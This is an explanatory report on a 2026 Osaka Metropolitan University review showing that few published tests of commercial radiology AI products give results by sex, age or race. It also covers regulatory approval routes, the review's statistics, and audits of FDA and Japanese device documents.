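# The 2026 Osaka study of demographic reporting in medical AI

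## How medical imaging AI is tested and approved

*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) examined 545 studies that tested commercial radiology AI products. Only 77 reported both the make-up of their patients by sex, age or race and the product's accuracy in the same groups.

The Osaka review appeared in *European Radiology* in June 2026, and Osaka Metropolitan University announced it to the press that September. Radiology is the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from images such as X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms and ultrasound. A radiology AI product is software that takes an image and returns something a doctor can use, such as a box around a suspicious spot or the volume of a brain region. Developers train it on example images instead of writing its rules by hand. Most products do one narrow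 job. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2021) catalogued 100 products on sale in Europe, of which 38 dealt with the brain and nervous system and 31 with the chest.

### One product from training to sale

Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a chest X-ray reader from the South Korean company Lunit, was tested in 34 published studies, more than any other product in the Osaka review. Developers make this type of reader by training a neural network on a large collection of old chest X-rays. Each X-ray has a label, which may come from a radiologist's report or from a diagnosis that doctors later confirmed. During training, a computer compares the network's output with the label, adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across the whole collection many times. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), MAIRA-2, a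 radiology research model, was trained on about 1.4 million chest X-rays, far fewer than the 1.7 billion pictures used to train one general-purpose image model.

The trained network gives each new X-ray a score. The maker picks a threshold, and the product flags every patient whose score is above it.

Good results on the training images prove little, because a large network can fit the quirks of one hospital's scanners and patients. A validation study runs the finished product on an external test set, meaning patients whose data were not used to build it, and compares its output with the best available evidence of who has the disease. For tuberculosis, that evidence is usually a laboratory test on sputum. Van Leeuwen and colleagues cite an estimate that only 6% of recent papers on medical deep learning included independent external data. The Osaka review included only studies that had used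 such data.

Walston and colleagues collected 64 sensitivity figures for the Lunit reader from 27 studies, and these averaged 84%. To sell such a product, the maker has to satisfy a regulator, usually with its own test results. Journal articles about the product may come out before or after sales begin.

### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the product flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Prevalence is the share of tested patients who have the disease. The table below applies the Lunit average sensitivity of 84% to 1,000 imaginary patients. The specificity of 90% and prevalence of 10% are round numbers chosen for illustration.

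| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 84 | 90 | 174 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 810 | 826 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The product misses 16 ill patients and raises 90 false alarms, so slightly fewer than half of the patients it flags are ill. That share depends on prevalence. If only 1% of the 1,000 patients had the disease, the same product would flag about 8 ill patients and 99 healthy ones, with no change in its sensitivity or specificity. In the 21 tuberculosis datasets that Walston and colleagues tabulated, prevalence ranged from 0.2% to about 60%. Prevalence also limits what a test set can show, because only patients with the disease count towards sensitivity. Here, only 100 of the 1,000 patients have it, and splitting them by sex would leave about 50 in each group.

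Lowering the threshold detects more ill patients but also wrongly flags more healthy ones. Many studies therefore also report the area under the curve (AUC), which summarizes performance across all possible thresholds. The AUC is the probability that the product scores a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

### Describing the patients and giving results for each group

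Composition reporting means stating how many test patients belonged to each sex, age band, or racial or ethnic group. Subgroup performance reporting means stating how well the product did in each of those groups. Readers can easily mistake the first for the second, because a full table of patient characteristics makes a paper look thorough.

For example, Bosman and colleagues tested computer analysis of chest X-rays for tuberculosis at health facilities in Lesotho and South Africa. Walston and colleagues list the study with 553 men, 679 women and an overall sensitivity of 90%. A paper that gave only those three numbers would have done composition reporting only. Its readers could not tell whether the software had missed 10% of the ill patients of each sex, or 5% of one and 15% of the other, which gives the same total if equal numbers of men and women were ill. Subgroup performance reporting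 would add two sensitivities, one for the men with tuberculosis and one for the women.

Of the 545 studies, 392 described their patients by at least one of the three characteristics, but only 77 of those also reported results broken down that way. Reporting was better for the Lunit reader than for most, with 16 of its 34 studies giving results for at least one group.

Results by group matter because they can reveal algorithmic bias, which here means that a product consistently performs worse for one group of patients than for another, rather than by chance in a small sample. The term does not imply intent. An overall score can hide this gap because it is an average weighted by group size, so good results in a large group can outweigh bad ones in a small group.

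### What approval certifies

In the United States, a maker needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The usual route is the 510(k), in which the maker shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a "predicate", a device already legally on sale. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) quotes the FDA's requirement that the device have the same intended use and that any technical differences not "raise different questions of safety and effectiveness". The maker must show that the device is as safe and effective as its predicate but need not run a new clinical trial. The FDA cleared a chest X-ray reader from the company DeepHealth this way in September 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Because the standard is relative, if the predicate did poorly in some group of patients,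 a successor can match it overall and do just as poorly in that group, unless the FDA's reviewers ask for results by group.

Devices that do not fit this pattern have two other routes. De Novo classification is for devices of low to moderate risk that have no predicate. Once authorised, such a device can serve as a predicate for later ones. Premarket approval is for high-risk devices and is the strictest route, because the maker must supply clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness, often from trials. AI makers seldom use either route. In *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Mesko (2026) counts 1,553 AI devices with 510(k) clearance, 40 with De Novo classification and 21 with premarket approval.

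The FDA publishes online summaries of the devices it authorises, but warns on its list page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, that these summaries omit most of the information an application may contain.

In the European Union, a medical device needs a CE mark, which certifies that it meets the requirements of EU law. The device's risk class determines how much outside checking it needs. Under the rules in force until May 2021, makers of class I products certified their own products, while class II products had to pass an audit by a notified body, an outside organisation whose checks include the validation results. Of the 100 products Van Leeuwen and colleagues reviewed, 32 were in class I and 53 in class IIa, and similar products for reading chest X-rays were sometimes in different classes. The Medical Device Regulation then tightened the rules, and observers expected most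 imaging AI to move into class IIa or IIb.

The regulation requires makers to hold clinical evidence for each product and to monitor its performance after sale. This material is not public, according to Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*. Makers also need not publish their monitoring results, Ward writes in *Dutch team pinpoints key trends in radiology AI*. Registration has been incomplete too. The tuberculosis reader CAD4TB went on sale in October 2014, yet *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, a survey of 14 class IIb products, found no entry for it in EUDAMED, the EU's device database.

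Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Act has covered stand-alone software since 2014. The health minister approves higher-risk products after a state agency, the PMDA, reviews the maker's data on quality, efficacy and safety. Lower-risk products that fit an existing certification standard can go to a registered private certifier instead. Walston and colleagues used the American and European databases to confirm that a product was on sale, so their count excludes products approved only in Japan.

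None of these systems requires the maker to publish its evidence in a peer-reviewed journal. Walston and colleagues say this of the American and European rules, and add that authorisation there shows that a product performs appropriately for its intended use, not that it is safe and unbiased for particular groups. A regulator may hold results by sex or age that no outsider has seen, so a lack of published results does not prove that nobody ran the test. But without published results, a hospital choosing between two products cannot look up how each performs for these groups.

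### The size of the market and its published evidence

The FDA's list held 1,614 AI devices after its update of 4 September 2026, which covered decisions up to the end of June. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them, or 76%, by Mesko's count. The number of listed devices per year rose from 6 for 2015 to 335 for 2025.

The FDA compiles the list mainly by searching its public summaries for AI-related terms and does not regard it as comprehensive. It also adds devices late, which is why Stanford HAI has 1,357 devices for December 2025, while the September 2026 version of the list contains 1,433 with decisions up to the end of 2025. The radiology figure includes whole MRI scanners and ultrasound machines with some AI inside, as well as software for finding tumours.

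The fullest survey of the evidence in Europe is by Antonissen and colleagues, who searched for peer-reviewed papers published up to March 2023 on 173 CE-marked radiology products from 90 companies. They found at least one paper for 66% of the products. The 2020 survey by van Leeuwen and colleagues had found papers for 36 of 100. Part of the rise comes from products getting older. Among the 85 products that appear in both surveys, the share with a paper rose from 39% to 81%, so many of them had been on sale for some time before anyone published a test.

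One paper is little evidence, however, and 39% of the 173 products had only one to three. Of the 421 papers new to the later survey, 57% measured diagnostic accuracy, and about 24% examined whether the software changed doctors' decisions, patients' health or costs. Only 45% were independent of the company selling the product, 16% followed patients forward in time instead of using old images, and 10% used data from more than one country. Data from a single country will often lack whole groups of patients on whom a product is used once it is sold abroad. The survey did not record whether the papers gave results by sex, age or race, so the 66% is the maximum share of products that could have had such results in print.

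Lunde (2026) linked the 1,357 American devices to trial registers and the medical literature, and found peer-reviewed publications for only 12 of them, or 0.9%. Lunde probably counted only publications from registered prospective trials, leaving out the retrospective studies that make up most of the field. The search could link just 34 of the devices to such trials. The share of devices with any published accuracy study must be higher than 0.9%, because the Osaka review alone found 545 studies covering 252 products. But on Lunde's stricter standard the American evidence is very thin, since only 3 of the 1,357 devices had been tested for their effect on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

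## What the Osaka study counted and what it found

Walston and colleagues checked whether published accuracy studies broke down their patients and results by demographic group. Their paper is a scoping review, which maps what researchers have published on a subject and where the gaps are. A systematic review usually pools results to answer a narrow question, such as how sensitive a test is. The Osaka review therefore counted studies and did not estimate how much worse any product performs for any group.

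### Search and inclusion rules

One author searched the Health AI Register and PubMed on 29 November 2024 for papers published since the start of 2010. The register is an independent online catalogue of CE-marked imaging products with links to the papers on each, and Antonissen and colleagues took their 173 products from it. PubMed is the US government's index of biomedical research. The register supplied 678 records, of which 306 met the inclusion rules, and PubMed supplied 868, of which 239 did, for a total of 545 studies. The main finding does not depend on the choice of database, since 16% of the register studies and 15% of the PubMed studies had results for at least one demographic group.

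Walston and colleagues print the full PubMed query in their supplement. Part of it matched papers on AI and CT, MRI or mammography that also contained a phrase such as "CE mark" or "commercially available product". The rest matched nearly 200 company names, mostly those of specialist software firms. The list omits Siemens, GE and Philips, which make scanners and also sell AI. Studies of their products could enter only through the register or the general search terms, which did not cover plain X-rays or ultrasound, so the set of 545 is probably incomplete. Walston and colleagues write that they struggled to identify relevant studies because PubMed's standard index terms do not separate commercial products from research software.

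To be included, a study had to test a product listed by the FDA or in EUDAMED, with an AI component that works on radiological images. "AI" meant software with parameters that training can adjust, which excluded older image-processing methods with fixed rules. The study also had to use an external test set of human patients and compare the product's output numerically with a reference standard. Studies from before a product had its commercial name could count if the reviewer could identify the product.

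Walston and colleagues left out studies that used a product to investigate some other question, because those studies rely on the product's accuracy without testing it. They also left out studies of cost and workflow, conference abstracts, posters and company white papers. A product therefore counts as having no results by sex or age if its maker published them only in a white paper.

### What counted as reporting

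A study counted as reporting composition if it divided its patients into at least two groups by sex, age, or race or ethnicity and gave the number in each. It counted as reporting subgroup performance if it gave a figure for the product's performance in at least two such groups.

These tests are lenient about quality. One characteristic is enough, and a paper that reports one sensitivity for 30 men and another for 25 women counts as much as a paper with thousands of each. But the information has to be in a particular form. A paper that gave only the average age of its patients did not pass on age, although many readers would say it had described their ages. A paper that reported no significant difference between men and women, but gave no figures, did not pass on results.

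The count of 77 is stricter still, because it includes only studies that reported both patient numbers and results for the same characteristic. Another six studies reported results for groups without giving the number of patients in those groups.

| Characteristic | Studies where it applies | Gave patient numbers by group | Gave results by group | Gave both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 453 | 366 | 62 | 59 |
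| Age | 545 | 79 | 67 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 545 | 45 | 9 | 8 |
| Any of the three | 545 | 392 | 83 | 77 |

The row for sex leaves out 92 studies of organs such as the breast and prostate, where comparing men and women makes no sense.

Most composition reporting is a count of men and women. Of the 392 studies that described their patients, 366 did so by sex, and the other 26 were mostly breast studies. The rule about age bands partly explains why age looks very badly reported. More troubling, 27 of the 67 studies with results by age did not say how many patients were in each band. A sensitivity of 70% in patients over 75 means little if readers cannot tell whether it is based on ten patients or a thousand.

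Reporting was worst for race and ethnicity. Only 45 of the 545 studies gave a breakdown, and 12 of those acknowledged that their patients came mainly from one group. Eight of the 45 also gave results by race or ethnicity. According to the supplement, three of these tested mammography products, two tested chest X-ray readers, and the other three tested software for lung CT, brain CT and bone X-rays. Only two of the 545 studies gave both patient numbers and results for all three of sex, age and race. One was a 2023 brain CT study with 1,236 patients, and the other was a 2024 chest X-ray study with 20,944.

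The 545 studies cover 252 products from 142 manufacturers. The 77 that give both patient numbers and results by group cover 52 products from 38 manufacturers. The other 200 products have at least one published accuracy study, but none that gives both. Most products had little chance of having such a study, because 135 had a single study and only nine had ten or more. Lunit's chest X-ray reader accounts for 16 of the 77 studies, about a fifth. The figures leave out products with no published studies, which made up about a third of those Antonissen and colleagues surveyed, so the share of all products on sale with published results by group is probably well below 52 in 252.

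The 77 studies also vary widely in size. Based on the patient numbers in the supplement, the median study had 1,099 patients, eight studies had fewer than 100, and one MRI study had eight patients.

### Differences between types of scan

Reporting varied more by type of image than by any other factor Walston and colleagues examined. The figures below are based on the 83 studies that reported any results by group, whether or not they gave patient numbers.

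| Type of image | Studies | Gave patient numbers by group | Gave results by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 215 | 170 (79%) | 21 (10%) |
| MRI | 90 | 62 (69%) | 7 (8%) |
| Chest X-ray | 79 | 66 (84%) | 24 (30%) |
| Other X-ray | 63 | 53 (84%) | 19 (30%) |
| Mammography | 62 | 21 (34%) | 10 (16%) |
| Ultrasound | 27 | 15 (56%) | 2 (7%) |

The remaining nine studies used nuclear medicine scans or a mixture of CT and MRI, and none gave results by group.

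Studies of X-ray products gave results by group about three times as often as studies of CT products, although both described their patients almost equally often. Results by group were also more common in studies of bones (20 of 88) and lungs (30 of 139) than in studies of the brain (10 of 117) and heart (7 of 68). A hospital that wants to buy a chest X-ray reader is therefore more likely to find results by sex or age than one that wants brain software. According to Antonissen and colleagues, brain software is the largest category on the European market.

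The low figure for patient numbers in mammography is partly due to the counting rules. Sex did not count for breast studies, so they could qualify only by reporting age bands or a racial breakdown. The same rule applied to the 16 prostate studies, and none of them qualified.

### Whether reporting has improved

Many researchers have called for better reporting over the past decade, so it matters whether reporting has improved. Walston and colleagues tested for a trend using logistic regression, a method for modeling yes-or-no outcomes, to relate whether a study reported a given item to its year of publication.

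The method uses odds, the number of studies that did something divided by the number that did not. The odds of reporting results by group are 83 divided by 462, or about 0.18. The regression estimates an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change with each later year.

The odds of reporting results by group rose by about 4% a year (odds ratio 1.039). The 95% confidence interval, the range of yearly odds ratios reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.959 to 1.127. The rise is not statistically significant (p = 0.347) because the interval includes 1, which means no change.

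The data are compatible with a modest decline, no change, or a large improvement, because the interval from 0.959 to 1.127 is for a yearly factor, which compounds. Over ten years, the odds would fall by a third at the lower end (0.959¹⁰ ≈ 0.66) and more than triple at the upper end (1.127¹⁰ ≈ 3.3), with a central estimate of 1.039¹⁰ ≈ 1.5. If 15% of studies gave results by group at the start of a decade, the share at the end could be anywhere from 10% to 37%, with 21% as the best single guess.

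In their abstract, Walston and colleagues correctly report this as "no evidence" that more recent studies did better. But in the discussion they write that such reporting "has not become more common in recent years", which the regression does not support. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that a significance test starts by assuming there is no effect, so a high p-value cannot confirm that assumption.

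Halsey estimates that this mistake appears in around half of scientific papers. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant result and estimated that 76% to 85% of such articles treat it as an absence of effect.

To argue properly for no change, researchers should decide in advance how small a change would be too small to matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies inside that range. Halsey recommends a 90% interval for this, which is a little narrower than the usual 95%. Calculated from the published regression and compounded over ten years, the 90% interval still runs from a fall of a quarter to almost a tripling. Few people would call a tripling too small to matter, so the question stays open. The number of studies with results by group has certainly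 grown, since 50 of the 77 date from 2022 to 2024, but the number without them has grown too.

Composition reporting did rise. The odds of reporting patient numbers by any of the three characteristics increased by 6.5% a year (odds ratio 1.065, p = 0.030), which nearly doubles them over a decade. For age bands alone, the odds increased by 13.2% a year (odds ratio 1.132, p = 0.014), which more than triples them. Walston and colleagues ran eight of these regressions at the 5% threshold, so one false positive would not be surprising, and neither rise is certain. For race and ethnicity, the yearly odds ratios were below 1, at 0.939 for patient numbers and 0.916 for results, but they are based on too few studies to establish a decline.

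The estimates are too close together to show that researchers have learned to describe their patients but not to break down their results. The yearly factors, 1.065 for describing patients and 1.039 for breaking down results, differ by less than the margin of error on either. The second falls short of significance partly because fewer studies gave such results, which makes the estimate less precise.

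### Sponsors and author ties

Walston and colleagues looked for two ways a company might affect demographic reporting and found no clear sign of either. A company might prefer not to publish figures that show its product performing badly in some group, or it might have the money and data for a more thorough study.

Of the 458 studies that described their funding, 78 received money from the product's maker. The odds ratio for reporting results by group, adjusted for publication year, was 1.010. The unadjusted rates were also similar. In the supplement's list, 12 of the 78 sponsored studies (15%) reported results by group, compared with 55 of the other 380 (14%). Authors had a direct relationship with the maker, such as employment, shares or payments, in 269 studies and no evident one in 276. The odds ratio for this comparison was 0.736, so studies with such ties reported results by group somewhat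 less often.

The caution about the time trend applies here too. The interval for sponsorship runs from 0.492 to 1.920, which is consistent with company money halving the odds or almost doubling them. The interval for author ties runs from 0.437 to 1.23. These intervals rule out a very large effect in either direction, but little else. They also concern only whether a study published a breakdown. A company could influence which studies are published at all, and a count of published papers cannot detect that.

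### The press release

Most people who know of the review probably learned of it from Osaka Metropolitan University's *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026), a press release of 2 September. Its main figures are right, but it differs from the paper in ways that change the meaning.

The university's release describes the material as 545 studies "with reported demographic subgroup data", but according to the paper only 392 of them had any. The other 153, more than a quarter, did not give patient numbers by sex, age band or race. A reader of the release would not know about these studies, so the problem would seem to lie only in missing results and not also in how studies describe their patients.

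The opening of the release also describes AI that picks up bias from the human-made content it "scrapes", then copies and amplifies harmful stereotypes. That description fits generative models such as chatbots, which are trained on text and pictures from the internet. The review mostly covers narrow image readers trained on labelled medical scans. These can still go wrong for particular groups, but usually for other reasons, such as too few training images from a group. Something like copying can happen when the labels come from radiologists' reports, because a network trained on doctors' misses will learn to repeat them. But the review did not look at training data, and none of its counts concern stereotypes.

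Osaka Metropolitan University repeats the overstatement about the trend in its release and bases it on the wrong evidence. The release describes a calculation about sample sizes in tuberculosis studies, then uses the words "This revealed" to introduce the claim that reporting has not become more common. The calculation has no bearing on change over time.

The review covers only commercial radiology products, although the headline refers to "medical AI". It did not examine AI that reads skin photographs or heart tracings, predicts which patients will deteriorate, or drafts clinical notes. Walston and colleagues are similarly imprecise in their paper's conclusion, which refers to "medical AI products" in general.

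### Limits

The most serious weakness in the method, which Walston and colleagues acknowledge, is that only one of the paper's five authors designed and performed the work. The Joanna Briggs Institute guidance they followed recommends that two people screen studies independently. Many scoping reviews fall short of this. *A scoping review on the conduct and reporting of scoping reviews* covered 494 of them and found that 34% reported that two people independently screened titles and abstracts, 10% reported that one person did so alone, and most of the others did not make the number clear.

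A reviewer working alone can miss studies that belong in the count. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* (Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2022) cites a randomised trial in which single screeners missed 13% of relevant studies on average and pairs missed 3%. If Walston and colleagues missed 13%, about 80 studies are missing from the 545. If those studies were missed at random, the 14% figure would stay the same. If none of them gave results by group, it would fall to 12%. Even if all of them did, which is very unlikely, it would rise only to 25%, so reporting by group would still be uncommon.

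A lone reviewer can also misread the included studies. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, gathered research on how often reviewers make mistakes when copying data from papers. In one experiment, the typical reviewer left out 10% to 12% of the data, and experience made little difference. Those reviewers were extracting trial results, which is harder than noting whether a breakdown exists. Still, the most likely mistake in the Osaka review is missing a breakdown in a paper's appendix, which would make 77 too low. If the review missed 12% of the breakdowns, the true number would be about 88, or 16% of the 545 studies. The supplement lists the 77 studies, so outsiders can check them, but it does not list the other 468, where any missed breakdowns would be.

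The search ended in November 2024, so the review omits two years of publications in a fast-growing field. Reporting guidelines issued in 2024 and 2025 came too late to affect these studies much.

Walston and colleagues also did not weight products by use. A product installed in hundreds of hospitals counts the same as one that hardly anyone has bought, so the figures do not give the share of patients whose scans go through software with published results for people like them. They did not compare performance between groups either. Their spreadsheet has columns for results by sex, age and race, but the paper contains no analysis of those values, so the review is not evidence of bias or fairness in any product.

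The study's authors declare one interest, their relationships with Medical AI Promotion Institute, Inc. The declaration appears in Asia Research News' copy of the press release, *Check for copycat bias in medical AI*, but not on the university's own page. It does not specify which authors are involved or what kind of relationship they have. *生成AI時代のSaMDと規制の在り方*, a set of slides by the company's head, Shimahara, describes a Tokyo firm founded in November 2023 that collects and supplies medical data, advises on medical AI and its regulation, and develops medical AI itself. It hopes to manage more than 30 million images by 2030. The firm could gain if makers had to buy more varied test data or more advice, so the study's recommendations deserve closer scrutiny than its counts, which depend on what others published. JST PRESTO, a Japanese government research programme, funded the study.

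### The argument in premises

The counts matter because of an argument they support, which Walston and colleagues make in pieces across the paper. Put in order, it runs:

1. A radiology AI product can perform differently in different groups of patients.
2. A good overall score does not rule this out.
3. Published studies rarely give results by group.
4. Where studies do have the patients for a comparison, there are often too few of them to detect a difference that matters.
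5. So the published evidence does not show that these products work equally well for all patients.

The conclusion is about the published evidence. It would hold even if every product on the market treated every group alike, because nobody could tell that from the literature. Readers tend to infer that the products are biased, and the university encourages this with a picture caption suggesting that medical AI "may be forming and amplifying healthcare bias". It is equally wrong to infer from the lack of published gaps between groups that the products are fair, because so few people have published checks for such gaps.

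The review's own contribution is the claim that published results by group are rare. The count supports this, since no plausible error would bring the share near half. The claim holds for the field as a whole, but not for every product. A few, such as the Lunit reader, have published material that a buyer should examine before applying the general conclusion.

Overall scores can hide a gap between groups as a matter of arithmetic, and Walston and colleagues give a formula for how low a group's result could be. The claim about small samples has narrower support. It is based on one calculation for tuberculosis, in which 14 of 21 datasets were probably too small to compare men and women. Datasets for other diseases may be better or worse.

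The review relies on earlier research for the possibility that AI performs differently across patient groups. Walston and colleagues cite work showing that AI can recognise a patient's sex or race from a scan without specific training, and that it may use such cues instead of signs of disease. The case for reporting results by sex, age and race depends on this possibility. Nobody asks for results by eye colour, for example, because there is no reason to expect a difference. The missing breakdowns would be harmless if measured gaps between these groups were always trivial.

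The other place to press is the word "published", because a regulator may already hold the breakdown that a product's papers lack.

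## What audits of regulators' files and other specialties found

The documents that regulators and makers release to the public contain about as little demographic information as journal papers, so they don't fill the gap left by low reporting in journals. Researchers audit these documents by taking a complete set, such as the device summary for every AI product on the FDA's list, and counting how many contain a given item. American summaries have improved since 2021, starting from almost nothing.

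The audits' main percentages range from zero to more than half. Much of that spread arises because the teams counted different things and divided by different totals, so the raw figures are a poor basis for comparison.

### American device summaries up to 2023

*Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Biases, and the Optimization of Health Outcomes* describes an early count by the news outlet STAT. The FDA approved 161 AI products between 2012 and 2020, and the public documents for 73 of them stated how much patient data was used for validation. Thirteen of those 73 had a breakdown by gender and seven had one by race. Seven is 10% of the 73 products but 4% of all 161. The choice of denominator makes a similar difference in later audits.

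*Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the summaries of 692 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. Some demographic information about the test patients appeared in 153 summaries (22.1%). Age appeared in 134 (19.4%) and race or ethnicity in only 25 (3.6%). These figures concern composition reporting, and the team did not count how many summaries gave results by group.

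Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, audited almost the same set, 691 devices that the FDA cleared up to July 2023. They did look for a "bias assessment", meaning separate performance figures for groups defined by race, sex, age or some other factor. Sixty summaries (8.7%) had one. Of these, 49 gave results by sex, 37 by age and 17 by race or ethnicity. In the Osaka review, 15% of journal studies gave results by group, so the regulator's public files were worse than the journals on this measure.

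The two audits differ on how many summaries reported participants' demographics, probably because Lin and colleagues counted only summaries that gave race or ethnicity. Lin and colleagues found "demographic characteristics" in only 31 summaries (4.5%), while Muralidharan and colleagues found demographic information in 153. Lin and colleagues sorted all 31 by the share of participants from racial or ethnic minorities: 13 had less than 20%, nine had 20% to 50%, and nine had more than 50%. A summary that gave only age and sex would not fit into any of these bands. Also, 49 summaries gave results by sex, which would be odd if only 31 described their patients at all.

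Lin's 31 is therefore best compared with Muralidharan's 25 for race or ethnicity. The gap of six devices is probably due to how people read the documents, and it is not meaningful between two such audits. The teams disagreed even on how many summaries give a sample size. Lin and colleagues counted 323, and Muralidharan and colleagues counted 257. In the Muralidharan audit, one expert read each summary, and the group discussed only the unclear cases. That paper's discussion also gives a figure of 14.5% for race, which does not match the 3.6% in its results.

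### Newer American devices

Summaries for recent devices report patient demographics more often. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined 168 devices from 2024. Sex appeared in 73 summaries (43.5%), race or ethnicity in 26 (15.5%), and at least one of the two in 77 (45.8%). Muralidharan and colleagues had found about as many summaries with race or ethnicity in all the years from 1995 to 2023.

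The abstract of the 2024 audit states that 15.5% of summaries "provided demographic data", but that figure covers only race or ethnicity. The share reporting any demographic information had roughly doubled from Muralidharan's 22.1%, so comparing 22.1% with 15.5% would wrongly suggest that reporting had got worse. Almarie and colleagues downloaded the FDA's list in May 2025. Since the FDA adds devices late, their 168 devices will not include every device from 2024.

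Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined all 903 devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024. They found a clinical performance study in the summaries of 505. Of those, 145 (28.7%) had information on sex subgroups and 117 (23.2%) on age subgroups, or 16% and 13% of all 903 devices. The audit does not separate patient numbers from results, so some of these summaries may give only the number of patients in each subgroup.

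The most recent audit, *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026), needs the most careful reading. The researchers downloaded 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 and looked for evidence on six principles of trustworthy AI, including fairness. They searched for keywords such as "fairness" and "bias", then read the passages to judge whether each contained real evidence. They also read summaries in which the search had found nothing. They then excluded 586 summaries for containing no relevant evidence and calculated their percentages from the other 519.

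Of these 519 summaries, 130 had evidence on fairness, which gives the published figure of 25.0%. But the 586 excluded summaries belong in the denominator too, because a summary with no evidence on any principle has none on fairness. With all 1,105 included, the share is 11.8%. The reason for the exclusion is also unclear, because 128 of the 519 summaries that were kept had no evidence on any of the six principles either. Only 391 of the 1,105, or 35%, had evidence on at least one principle.

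Fairness is also a broader category than subgroup performance reporting. A summary could qualify with a subgroup analysis, a strategy for reducing bias, or a comparison of performance across populations. Salih and colleagues write that most of the evidence consisted of subgroup analyses, but these could cover clinical groups as well as demographic ones. Their coding guide also lists randomising the order of cases as a bias check, which doesn't measure how a product performs in women or older patients. The share of summaries with results by sex, age or race could therefore be lower than 11.8%.

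The fairness figure rose from 12.8% of included summaries in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025. Both percentages are too high for the same reason as the overall one, and the paper does not give exclusions by year. If the team excluded the same proportion every year, the true shares were about 6% and 16%. If it excluded few summaries from 2021 and many from 2025, the true share could in principle not have risen at all.

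Reporting on fairness did rise between 2021 and 2025, by at least 2.9 percentage points and probably by about 10. The smallest fraction that rounds to 33.5% is 52 out of 155, so at least 52 summaries from 2025 had evidence on fairness. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) counts 331 authorisations in 2025, so the share for that year was at least 15.7%. The share for 2021 was at most 12.8%, since putting the excluded summaries back can only lower it.

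### Japan and Europe

Four of the Osaka review's five authors also worked on an audit titled *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026). It examined the package inserts of the 20 AI radiology products that Japan's regulator had approved by the end of 2024. Japanese law requires makers to give users these documents, which contain essential information on a device's safety, efficacy and use. The audit left out products that private certifiers had passed.

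None of the 20 inserts gave all three of the test patients' age, sex, and nationality or ethnicity, and none gave results by any of these characteristics. Sixteen had no demographic breakdown. Three of the other four named only a country (the United States, Japan or Taiwan). The fourth was for software that checks fetal hearts on ultrasound, and the auditors recorded "fetus" under age.

Three inserts did give results by scanner manufacturer, but they had no similar breakdown for patients. One lung nodule detector had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Siemens and Canon ones. Some of the tests were also very small. The insert for another nodule detector describes 36 cases, too few for a breakdown by sex to be of much use.

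Kikuchi and colleagues' paper lists among its affiliations the Medical AI Promotion Institute, the Tokyo firm to which the Osaka researchers declared ties. In their discussion, Kikuchi and colleagues argue that companies with expertise in Japan's medical data laws are "uniquely positioned" to help run the missing validation studies. The firm's business fits that description, so the caution about the Osaka review's recommendations applies to this argument too.

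In Europe, makers' evidence stays confidential, so researchers have no equivalent files to audit. Windecker and colleagues point out that Europe also lacks a dedicated public list of CE-marked AI devices like the FDA's. The nearest substitute is to score what makers have made public. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* did this for its 14 products, using questions about intended use, training data, ethics, validation and deployment. Scores ranged from 6% to 61% of the available points, and the products without a scientific publication scored lowest. Journal papers therefore supply much of the public evidence on European products, and the Osaka review has already counted many of those papers.

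### Eye disease, cancer and registered trials

Ophthalmology was early to adopt AI. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* (Ong, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) covers 268 studies published in 15 leading eye journals between June 2020 and June 2023. These studies developed AI with patient data, and most of the tools may not have been on sale. Of the studies, 58.6% reported sex or gender and 35.8% reported race, ethnicity or ancestry. The first figure adds 122 studies that reported sex to 35 that reported gender, so it is too high if any study reported both.

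The pattern differs from radiology. In the Osaka review, 81% of the studies where sex was relevant gave a breakdown by sex, but only 8% of all studies gave one by race or ethnicity. The difference is partly due to definitions, because an eye study counted if it stated that the researchers had collected the characteristic, while Walston and colleagues required patient numbers for at least two groups. Funding may also matter, because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires the studies it funds to report on sex and minority groups, and it had funded 90 of the 268. Even so, only 46% of those 90 reported race.

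*Transparency and Representation in Clinical Research Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Oncology*, a scoping review of AI research on cancer, also found that few studies reported their patients' race. Both this review and the one on eye disease covered research rather than commercial products, so their findings suggest that the problem starts before companies have a product to sell.

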